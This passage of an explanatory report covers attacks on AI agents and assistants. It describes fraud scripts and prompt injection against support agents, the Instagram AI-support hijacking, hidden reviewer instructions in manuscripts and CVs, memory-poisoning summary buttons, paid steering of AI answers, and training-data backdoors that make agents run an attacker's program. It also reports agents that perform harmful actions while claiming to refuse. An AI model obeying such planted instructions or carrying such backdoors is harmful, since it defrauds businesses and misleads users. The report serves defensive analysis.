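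Payload splitting was the most successful technique, at 26.2%, followed by adversarial suffixes at 19.3%, role play and obfuscation at 12.3% each, and instruction manipulation at 10.2%. The two judges ranked the techniques in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.90), but each was also scoring its own replies, and Zhang did not check the scores against human scores. The Claude judge also failed to score some of the encoded scripts. Zhang writes in one place that the missing scores were filled in by hand, and in another that the analysis left them out.

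On average, about one script in six succeeded. The refund fraud in the previous section is profitable at any success rate above 0.375%, and even Claude's 6.5% is about seventeen times that. However, these models had no tools, so a successful attack produced only a promise and no money changed hands. The retailer's own code might have blocked the payment. But a real customer can reply to a refusal, which Zhang's scripts could not do. The rates may therefore overestimate or underestimate p, the chance of success, and they describe models from 2025.

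### Persistent attackers and newer models

Later work has filled in much of what Zhang left out. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) tested retail agents that had 33 working tools, a customer database and written rules explicitly forbidding what the attacker wanted. GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer and could not see the rules or the tools. It had a prepared story, changed tactics when the agent resisted, and kept going after a refusal. In one scenario, it tried to get a gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval.

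The six agents failed in 39% of attacks on average, ranging from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral Large 3. When the customer had the same goal and facts but no prepared tactics, the average was about 20%. When the customer made an honest, unrelated request before the attack, failures rose to between 42% and 66%. Repeating the full rules to two of the agents before the attack did not help. An honest opening request is therefore an easy way for a fraudster to raise p.

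These figures overstate the attacker's success because they include cases where an agent blocks the fraud but then mishandles a legitimate request. The 153 tests per agent are also less varied than they seem, because they consist of 17 scenarios, each in nine versions with different names and order details.

Pai and Xian ran a similar test on banking agents, which had 17 tools and had to look up rules in 698 internal documents. Four agents withstood between 49% and 65% of 107 attacks. Some attacks depend on what the caller said earlier, for example admitting that money belongs to other people before requesting an ordinary transfer. The agents did worst on money mules, who move illicit funds through their own accounts, and on first-party fraud, in which a genuine customer lies, for example by disputing a valid payment. Each attack ran only once. To pass, an agent had to do everything right,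 including giving the correct reason when it handed a case to a human, so some of the failures would have cost a bank nothing. But GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, played the fraudster, and a more capable model might have done more damage.

An agent can also carry out a harmful action and then refuse it in its reply. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits frequently did this. A benchmark that scores only the reply, like Zhang's, would count these cases as safe.

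*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested how far persistence can go by having sixteen AI agents share notes and try up to 320 injections in each of 100 scenarios. The agents planted text in the result of a tool that the target model was using, and tried to make it call an unrelated tool. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon as the target resisted in 66 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in ten and Gemini 3.7 Flash in six. Gemini 3.6 Flash and three models that anyone can download (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each resisted in one.

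The attacker's ability made a large difference. Within the first 150 tries, weaker Gemini models never got past Gemini 4 Argon, but when Argon was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 scenarios. Fraudsters can also use better models, so progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

However, the experiment made attacks easier than they would be against a retailer. The attackers saw a score after every try, and Google had switched off the filters it normally runs around its models. The actions were also harmless, so the models were less likely to treat them as suspicious. In a separate test with the filters on, a similar attacker with only 25 tries succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios.

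### Account thieves, forged senders and flattered reviewers

The best-documented fraud against an AI support desk happened at Instagram, whose owner, Meta, had let its support assistant reset passwords. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes a video of the method that circulated on Telegram. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to appear near the account holder's home town, then told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker used it to set a new password. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), Meta counted 20,225 hijacked accounts. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) later gave a higher figure.

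Some of the attackers wanted money and others wanted attention, but both groups used the same short script. Short account names are valuable, and the hackers claimed theirs would sell for more than half a million dollars; SC Media's *Meta AI customer support tricked into forwarding password reset codes* reports over a million. The attackers who wanted attention put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official.

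Meta estimates that the attacks began around April 17. It found the flaw on May 31, the weekend the defaced accounts and the video drew public attention. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. Sharing the script brought in more attackers, but the publicity probably helped end the scheme, so a thief who only wanted to sell account names would have done better to keep quiet.

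Meta says that the assistant worked as intended and that separate code failed to check whether the new email address belonged to the account. If that is right, the attackers hardly had to persuade the assistant, and a model better at spotting lies might not have stopped them.

Other support desks have made similar mistakes. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that Inti De Ceukelaire, a security researcher, spent a few weekends testing AI customer-service chatbots. Some accepted a forged sender address as proof that a message came from a customer. De Ceukelaire also found that attackers could use a feature for emailing chat transcripts to send phishing messages from the company's own address. De Ceukelaire reported the flaws, and the affected companies paid over $50,000 in bug bounties, which are rewards for such reports. A few weekends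 of skilled work can therefore be profitable, though a criminal might have earned more or less than that.

Kurakin and colleagues mention media reports of authors who hide instructions in their scientific manuscripts, telling any AI reviewer to write a positive review, which gives them a better chance of publication. The instructions become visible when somebody inspects the text that the model receives instead of the page as it looks in print. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 papers on prompt-injection attacks, four of which concern AI reviewers.

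A job applicant can hide the same kind of text in a CV. The applicant might have even more reason to try it, because one file can go to hundreds of employers, and those whose software ignores the text usually won't notice it. This attack fits better under the business layer than the data layer, even though the system reads the text as data, because the applicant submits the file through the employer's ordinary process and is a party to the decision.

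### What each defence does to the attacker's sums

Four kinds of defence suit this layer, and each affects a different part of the attacker's profit. The table applies them to the refund fraud from the previous section, which cost the attacker $0.10 per attempt and earned $40 per success. The assumed effects of the defences are invented.

| Defence | Assumed effect | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|
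| None | | $18,500 |
| The agent cannot refund more than $25 | B falls to $25 | $11,000 |
| A person approves refunds above $25 | The fraudster claims only $25 | $11,000 |
| Refunds wait a few days, and staff stop half the false ones | Average B falls to $20 | $8,500 |
| Each claim needs a verified account that costs $2 to obtain | c rises to $2.10 | −$1,500 |

The identity check is the only defence that makes the fraud unprofitable by itself. It would have to add $1.85 to the cost of each attempt, or 48 cents if the business also used the $25 cap and the waiting period.

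**Authority limits** are rules about what the agent can do, whatever it has agreed to. A cap on each refund reduces B, and a cap on refunds per customer raises c by making the fraudster open more accounts. These limits belong in ordinary code that checks the model's request before the payment system acts on it, because a customer may persuade the model to ignore a limit that exists only in the system prompt. Hashemi Rad and colleagues found that such checks cut the average failure rate from 39% to 31%. A second language model that reviewed each action did about as well, at 30%, but let fewer legitimate requests through. Many failures remained with the coded checks because they could not detect violations evident only from the conversation. The checks also don't stop the agent from making promises. The British chatbot had no power to grant discounts, but the discount code it invented still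 led to a legal threat, so a company may need to restrict what its agent can offer as well as what it can do.

**Human approval** lowers p for large claims, since the fraudster must also fool a person. It does little about claims just under the threshold, which is why it yields the same profit as the cap in the table. The reviewer also needs to see the model's full input. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) note in *The Devil is in the Context* that a person who inspects the source of a request can miss an instruction if the review screen omits hidden text. An attacker can also fake the approval. In one attack by Chen and colleagues, a made-up email thread led an agent to conclude that the user had agreed to release confidential data. Approval should therefore reach the payment system through a channel that customers cannot write to. Human approval also takes time, and none of the eight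 defences against prompt injection that Wang and colleagues tested was at once trustworthy, useful and fast.

**Reversible actions** reduce both the defender's damage and the share of B that the attacker keeps. The shop owner cancelled the £8,000 order before losing anything. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) told users that the company had cancelled unused password links and required new passwords, but these steps could not undo the exposure of any private messages an intruder had already read. Store credit is easier to take back than cash, and a delayed payment is easier to stop than one already made. Reversal depends on somebody noticing in time. Victims of the Instagram thefts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about their problem, which cut Meta off from an obvious source of warnings.

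**Identity checks** reduce p for anyone pretending to be someone else. They also raise c for a fraudster who needs many accounts, and make a sanction more likely because the company knows whom to pursue. Pai and Xian consider identity verification the most important control in their banking tests. Its value depends on how hard the proof is to fake. A VPN defeated Meta's location check, and a forged sender address defeated some of the chatbots that De Ceukelaire tested. The hackers who published the Instagram video said that their method failed against accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports one user's claim to the contrary. Identity checks can't stop a genuine customer from falsely claiming that a kettle arrived broken or never arrived.

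## Steering what AI assistants read and recommend

The retailer can check who requests a refund from its AI agent, but not who writes the web pages its purchasing assistant reads. A kettle seller may win an order by publishing a page that steers the assistant, without contacting the retailer. The same method works on the chatbots people use to choose hotels, health products and news.

### How an answer comes together

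As with the refund agent, software gathers material for the model before it answers. This can include web pages, documents and memory, which is a store of facts and preferences kept between conversations. When someone asks for the best kettle supplier, the assistant often turns the question into several searches. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for marketers, these can cover comparison pages, "best of" lists, reviews and forums. The model then writes one answer from the results and any relevant memories.

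AI models tend to present a claim as the consensus if it appears often, in a tidy format and apparently from many sources, according to Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI centre at a Chinese government research institute, in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026). But a page that an AI company collects may have no influence on the answer. Wang Sheng, of the state news site People's Daily Online, told the newspaper that the companies clean, sort and weight what they collect, and that the sources listed under an answer are not necessarily the ones that determined it.

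A place in an AI assistant's answer is valuable because many people see it and few sellers get one. About half of people now use AI to search online, according to Which?, a British consumer organisation. In a study described in The Next Web's *AI is choosing which online stores you see*, about 74% of home and living shops did not appear in answers from Google's Gemini. The study scanned each shop only once, so the true figure may differ, but these shops have a clear reason to pay for visibility. It is less clear how much a mention earns. In tests by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, described in Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT cited one page far more often than before, but the effect on business was modest.

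### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Recommendation poisoning means planting instructions or content so that AI assistants favour a chosen company or source. Microsoft's security researchers popularised the term in February 2026 with a study of memory poisoning, a variety in which an outsider inserts unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory. Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* explains how companies do this with a single click.

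A company places a button beside an article, offering to summarise it. The button is a link to an AI assistant, with a request already written into the web address. When the reader clicks, the assistant opens under the reader's own account and receives the request as if the reader had typed it. The request asks for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it saves this alongside the reader's real preferences. Weeks later, when the reader asks for advice on the same subject, the software may add the saved line to the model's input, with no reliable sign that the reader never wrote it.

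Over 60 days, the researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole passages of advertising copy. The researchers traced the practice to free, ready-made tools, including a software package and website plug-ins, whose promoters called them a growth hack for search marketing.

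The profit formula helps explain why ordinary companies do this. The plug-in brings the fixed cost F close to zero, the cost per attempt c is that of sending an email, and a single success can influence many later answers. A marketing department that has not broken into anything probably sees little risk of a sanction. A company with a real product can also profit when an assistant favors it only slightly, whereas a thief needs the victim to hand over money or a password. Most lists of attackers would include these companies only under "competitor", if at all.

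However, Microsoft counted only attempts, and did not measure how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether anyone bought anything as a result. Effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and the researchers could no longer reproduce several behaviours that others had reported earlier. The sample also excludes buttons that appeared only on websites, so presumably more than 31 companies are trying this. Microsoft sells the email security software that it recommends for finding such links, so it has some reason to stress the danger.

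A planted memory may also help people other than the company that planted it. Many of these companies' sites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that has stored a site as authoritative may give extra weight to whatever strangers write there, including malicious instructions. Users can check their assistant's saved memories and delete the ones they did not create, but few would think to.

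### The trade in AI answers

In most attempts to influence AI answers, sellers publish material that assistants are likely to find, without involving the assistant's memory. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO), after search engine optimisation. Some of it is harmless, such as a clear page of product specifications. The consumer rights programme that the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV aired on March 15, 2026 showed that it can also be harmful.

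For the programme, an industry insider invented a wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life", and entered it into GEO software bought openly on a Chinese shopping site. According to Caixin Global (2026), the software produced more than ten fake articles, and two AI models ranked the wristband highly within days. The articles included reviews by fictional customers and endorsements from non-existent experts, according to China Media Project (2026), a research group that studies Chinese media.

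Three-month subscriptions to such services cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan, or about $520 to $4,765. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place among the top three recommendations on any AI platform. If a seller makes $10 on each kettle, the cheapest subscription pays for itself after 52 extra sales and the most expensive after 477. The founder of one firm said that every business loves the service and uses it while hoping that others won't. Once rivals have bought places in the answers, an honest seller may have to pay just to stay visible.

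Beijing Youth Daily describes how providers do this work. The provider agrees with the client which assistants and search terms to target, collects the company's material, and places articles on paid news sites, which models weight more heavily, or on cheaper blogging accounts. It asks the assistants the same questions before and after placing the articles, and the job counts as successful if the brand appears only in the later answers. Many clients are small or new brands that cannot afford advertising on the big platforms. Makers of health products and cosmetics are also common clients, since margins are high and standards loose. In one case, a little-known liquor brand placed articles claiming that it outscored Moutai, China's most famous liquor, and several assistants then listed it among the country's top ten.

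The newspaper found in June that the trade had continued after it was exposed, and that the publicity had made more people aware of it. Providers had changed how they described their services, and now offered to improve the "accuracy" with which models understand a brand.

Caixin Global reports that listed companies meet their public relations firms and GEO providers before publishing earnings, to shape what chatbots will tell investors about them. The service costs about 50,000 yuan ($7,000) a quarter. Providers guarantee that 80–90% of investors who ask will see the tailored version, though nobody outside the trade seems to have checked this. Some clients also pay to plant damaging information about competitors.

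### Tests with products that do not exist

Several researchers have repeated the wristband trick under more controlled conditions. The marketing agency Fractl invented a company, and AI models recommended it in up to 100% of test runs, according to ConsumerAffairs. The American radio programme Marketplace mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand that ChatGPT recommended over real ones. A BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot-dog eater.

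In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, created a website and an official FAQ for a fictional paperweight brand, then planted contradictory stories elsewhere. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all relied on a fake investigation on the blogging site Medium over the brand's own account, and repeated its made-up founder and location. Another model never repeated the false stories, but never used the official website either.

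Invented names make these tests easier than real attacks, because nobody else has written about a fictional paperweight and the assistant has little to compare the false story with. The wristband and the deodorant are stronger evidence because they competed with real products that many people had reviewed. But Fractl found that about half of the recommended brands changed when it asked the same question twice, so a client who pays for a top-three position may hold it only some of the time.

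### Fake shops in real answers

In a study published in November 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeiters, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about each of 151 real brands. Each chatbot gave 2,265 answers. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that risky websites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

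Clubic's *Chatbots IA* reports that questions about a brand's regional websites produced risky links in 16% of answers, sometimes for brands that had no regional shops. Asking where to buy a brand produced them in only 6%, but just one of those 82 answers carried a warning.

The 718 "risky" domains comprised 351 suspected fakes and 367 dead domains, according to unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026). A dead domain can harm shoppers only if a fraudster registers it again. Podqi also wrote the questions itself and included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, so an ordinary shopper probably faces a lower risk. The security company Netcraft ran a narrower test, asking four assistants for the login pages of large banks and shops. Its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of 2,905 answers, or about 49.

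Neither study shows that the fraudsters were targeting chatbots, since an assistant that searches the web can also pick up scams built for ordinary search engines. The scams using the name of the British shoe and bag brand Russell & Bromley are a likelier case of opportunism. The brand went into administration in January 2026, and its new owner, Next, did not keep a separate website. TechSpot's *PSA* describes how people kept looking for the brand and ChatGPT linked to cloned shops offering discounts of up to 80%. The shops took orders, sent nothing and stole payment details. OpenAI later removed them from its search index.

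### Propaganda for chatbots

Governments also want to influence what AI assistants say. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles but has few human readers. Researchers therefore suspect that the articles are meant mainly for AI systems, a tactic they call LLM grooming. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

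*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal, disputes this. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots from Britain and Switzerland, repeating each one to allow for random variation. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim, and 8% linked to Pravda sites, often with a caution. All 34 answers with such links came from narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories or were on NewsGuard's list, and none came from questions about widely debunked claims. The researchers conclude that the chatbots were running into data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. They also fault NewsGuard for not publishing its questions and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

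Thirteen questions on a single day is a small sample, but newer tests fit the pattern. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran, most of them tied to current events. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters and failed less often than ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) instead chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers.

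The sceptics are probably right that most users will rarely meet this material. But a propagandist gets the most for the least effort in a data void, because one article on an ignored subject has no competitors. An attacker who understands this will look for voids or create them by inventing events, as the Harvard journal article partly concedes. The void explains why the tactic works, but somebody may still be using it on purpose.

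The defence against propaganda depends on whether it reaches an assistant through retrieval or through training. A company can stop its assistant from retrieving a website by blocking the address, but this does not undo the effect of text the model has already learned from.

The evidence for retrieval is stronger. For *LLM grooming, measured*, a study for NATO's strategic communications centre, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The share did not rise before the election, so the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how assistants retrieve sources. Defence24's *Russia did not need to take over artificial intelligence* adds that the rate for questions in Russian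 was 57.5% for Gemini and 16.8% for OpenAI's search. Of 4,531 citations of hostile sources, only 44 were to the Pravda network. Russia's foreign ministry and long-established Russian-language sites were cited far more often. Blocking Pravda would therefore achieve little, and citing the ministry is sometimes appropriate, for instance when a user asks about Russia's position. A citation doesn't mean that the assistant endorsed the claim.

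Researchers have shown that propaganda gets into AI training data, but seldom that anyone put it there to influence a model. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier, in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. The group also got an older Meta model to reproduce an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but could not do the same with pages from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of them. The model predates most Pravda content. The group's conclusion that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future answers goes beyond this evidence, since 40,000 pages are a tiny fraction of the billions in the archive and developers filter what they use.

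State media that have dominated a language for years can also influence what chatbots say. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), summarised in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, traces Chinese state-coordinated news from training data to chatbot answers. Such text made up 1.64% of the Chinese part of a large training dataset, over 40 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. When the researchers added scripted news to the training of a small model, its answers were more favourable to the government than the unmodified model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial chatbots also gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English in 75.3% of comparisons, but showed no such difference on questions unrelated to China. The researchers do not think the Chinese government planned this with chatbots in mind,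 though they expect governments to start trying to influence chatbots deliberately.

Some organisations already pay to steer what AI assistants read and recommend. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a supposed American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm created it and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. Nobody has shown that the site changed many AI answers, but the firm still got its money. This is the difference Casey noticed at Intel between an organisation's motive and that of the people it pays. It may also partly explain the volume of Russian output, since the people who run such campaigns have a reason to exaggerate their influence when they ask for next year's budget.

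### Where marketing becomes an attack

Companies have always tried to look good, so not every attempt to get into an AI answer can count as an attack. People who have tried to separate attacks from acceptable promotion use three criteria, which sometimes give different results.

Search Engine Journal classifies attempts to influence AI assistants by concealment and consent. Its scale runs from "grounding", which gives assistants evidence they can check, through "shaping", which is visible but slanted, to "poisoning", which is hidden, persistent and done without the user's consent. Fu Zhong, a former Chinese prosecutor whom Beijing Youth Daily interviewed, considers only whether the content is false. He treats flattering lies the same as smears, whether or not the author hid anything.

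| Method | Concealed? | Without the user's consent? | False? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary button that writes to memory | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Articles about the Apollo-9 wristband | Only who wrote them | Nothing of the user's changes | Yes |
| A company's own "best of" list that ranks itself first | No | Nothing of the user's changes | A matter of opinion |
| Cloned shop | Only who runs it | Nothing of the user's changes | Yes |

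A company that tells an assistant to remember it as a trusted source might pass Fu's test, because "trusted" is hard to disprove. The wristband articles would pass the test of consent. It seems sensible to treat failing any one of the criteria as failing overall, but the self-ranking list would still pass. Search Engine Journal gives the example of Shopify, which sells software for online shops and publishes dozens of such lists. ChatGPT has recommended Shopify and cited those lists as evidence.

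If a slanted list leads the retailer's purchasing assistant to order worse kettles, the retailer loses just as much whether or not the list was lawful. Its threat map therefore needs to include sellers who would never consider themselves attackers.

Lawyers in China disagree about how clear the law is. Zhao Binghao, a law professor quoted by Caixin Global, thinks advertising and competition laws leave liability for AI-generated content unsettled. Fu considers the boundary clear and blames weak enforcement. Violations are hard to prove because each article may look like ordinary promotion, and an assistant's wrong answer may be correct a day later. China's internet regulator has since made AI data poisoning a priority of an enforcement campaign.

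Google has clarified that its spam policies for search also cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers. These policies are a much greater threat to an established shop that depends on its search ranking than to a scammer who can quickly register a new web address. They also do not obviously apply to a button that opens another company's assistant directly. Microsoft filters known injection patterns and lets Copilot users inspect their saved memories.

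DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, ranks sources instead. It gives most weight to government sites, official brand sites and central state media, less to licensed local and trade media, and treats unlicensed blogging accounts as high-risk. This makes poisoning more expensive but does not stop it, because GEO providers already buy space on news sites. Some Chinese media figures want the government to issue a whitelist of sources. Such a list would probably have kept out the Apollo-9, but it would also favour the kind of scripted news that made answers more positive about the government in the experiment by Waight and colleagues.

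## Tampering with training data

Most companies that pay to steer AI assistants want to influence what those assistants read when they answer. An outsider can also tamper with the data a model learns from. The effect can outlast a planted web page, but the attacker may wait months or years for the model's release and may never find out whether the tampering worked.

### Where outsiders can get in

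Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in billions of web pages. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant. This stage usually includes fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by training on preferences, which are judgements about which of two answers is better. A fraud detector is simpler and usually learns from one set of labelled examples. Outsiders can alter this material at four points:

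- The public web: anyone can publish a page, edit Wikipedia or leave a comment, and a crawler (a program that collects web pages) may store it for the next model.
- Bought labels: somebody at the labelling company can mark fraudulent orders as honest. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) considers attackers who can change only labels, such as a loan applicant who wants the model to approve their loan.
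- User feedback: ratings and complaints often go back into training. A spam filter learns from the messages that users mark as spam or harmless, so a spammer with many accounts can vouch for their own messages.
- Fine-tuning sets: outside contractors write many of the example conversations. These sets are small enough for a developer to check more closely than the web.

### Spoiling a model or planting a backdoor

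Some attackers poison training data to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with and without corrupted text and compared how well they predicted clean text. The damage followed a power law, Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C is a constant. Standard theory predicts that a equals 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. In the experiments, a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length.

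To explain this, Halder and colleagues solved a much simpler regression model in which rare examples carry a lot of the information. In one setting, the exponent a is 1 if there is plenty of data for each thing the model has to learn, and 0.5 if there is not. When a is 0.5, a hundredth of the poison does a tenth of the damage. The link to real language models is a hypothesis. In any of these cases, a vandal must corrupt a sizeable share of the data, and has to plant more poison as datasets grow.

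A backdoor, by contrast, does no general damage. The theory of Halder and colleagues does not cover this case, and experiments suggest that dataset size matters much less for backdoors.

### The 250-document experiment

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (also called weights). The researchers trained larger models on more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the largest.

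The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger makes text noticeably worse, and in the poisoned models perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so twenty times as much clean text gave no protection.

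Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful questions only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Producing gibberish on command is one of the simplest behaviors to teach a model, and it is of little use to most attackers. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial model. An article from The Conversation, reposted by SoylentNews, therefore wrongly presents the result as applying to models of any size.

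Earlier work suggests that the gibberish backdoor might survive post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that a similar backdoor did so when poison made up 0.001% of the data. That was about a million of the dataset's 100 billion tokens, a little over twice as many as in 250 of Souly's documents.

### Why the number stays the same, and when it rises

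Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* They analyse a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of the examples in one class and relabels them as the other. If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary, the attack's success depends on πα², so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same success. If the neuron can also learn a new feature, success depends on πα⁴, and the attacker needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong.

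This helps explain why attackers can succeed with a tiny share of the data. It does not explain why the number of documents should be constant, since the theory deals only with shares. A phrase in a text also has no obvious strength that an attacker could increase.

Other experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on what the attacker wants to teach. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter model to secretly call a tool. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data, but no attempt with fewer than 750 succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. The attacker also needed at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, or the model tended to misbehave without the trigger.

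Pretraining an agent to do something dangerous seems to take much more tampering. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built agents that type commands into a computer, and planted a backdoor that made them download and run an attacker's program. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or any folder name containing a particular company's name. Such folders might already exist on that company's computers. The poisoned text was ordinary prose, such as a fake maintenance note presenting the command as routine.

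After clean post-training, the largest agent ran the program on 92.7% of prompts with the folder trigger and 10.5% of those with the rare string. A prompt counted as a success if the agent misbehaved at least once in 32 tries, so these figures overstate the chance in any single try. The poison made up 0.1% of the data, or about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not test the folder trigger at that level. An attacker who relied on 250 documents would probably have failed.

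### What survives further training

The evidence on whether post-training removes the effects of poisoning is mixed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text favouring one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, their 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the chosen company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6.

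| Study | Planted behaviour | Poison | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% of the data | Still measurable |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a program, folder trigger | About 500,000 documents | 92.7% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | Running a program, rare string | About 500,000 documents | 10.5% of prompts |
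| Hu and colleagues | Running a program, rare string | 2,500 documents | 1.4% of prompts |
| Graf and colleagues | Favouring one company | 0.1% of the data | 2.6 points above a clean model |

Hu's and Graf's studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Hu's larger agents were easier to attack: the folder trigger's success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the agents grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Graf's larger models lost more of the planted preference in fine-tuning. One possible reason is that clean training rarely affects a rule about an unusual situation, while general training on helpful answers may remove a mild bias. Both studies used small models, and neither shows what would happen in a commercial one.

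Developers cannot count on post-training to remove a backdoor. Preference training did not remove Hu's backdoor, which had a success rate of 92.0% before the training and 91.3% after. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), however, clean preference training switched off a backdoor that an attacker had planted in the fine-tuning data.

### What poisoning costs

The most quoted price for poisoning training data, $60, comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical*, a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues. It estimated that this sum would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures. The dataset's publishers distributed only web addresses and captions, so each developer had to download the pictures again. Some of the domains had expired and were for sale, and whoever bought one could put any picture at a listed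 address, where it would inherit the original caption. The researchers checked which domains were for sale and how many listed pictures each had hosted, then looked for the cheapest way to control 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 pictures. The price works out to 0.15 cents per picture.

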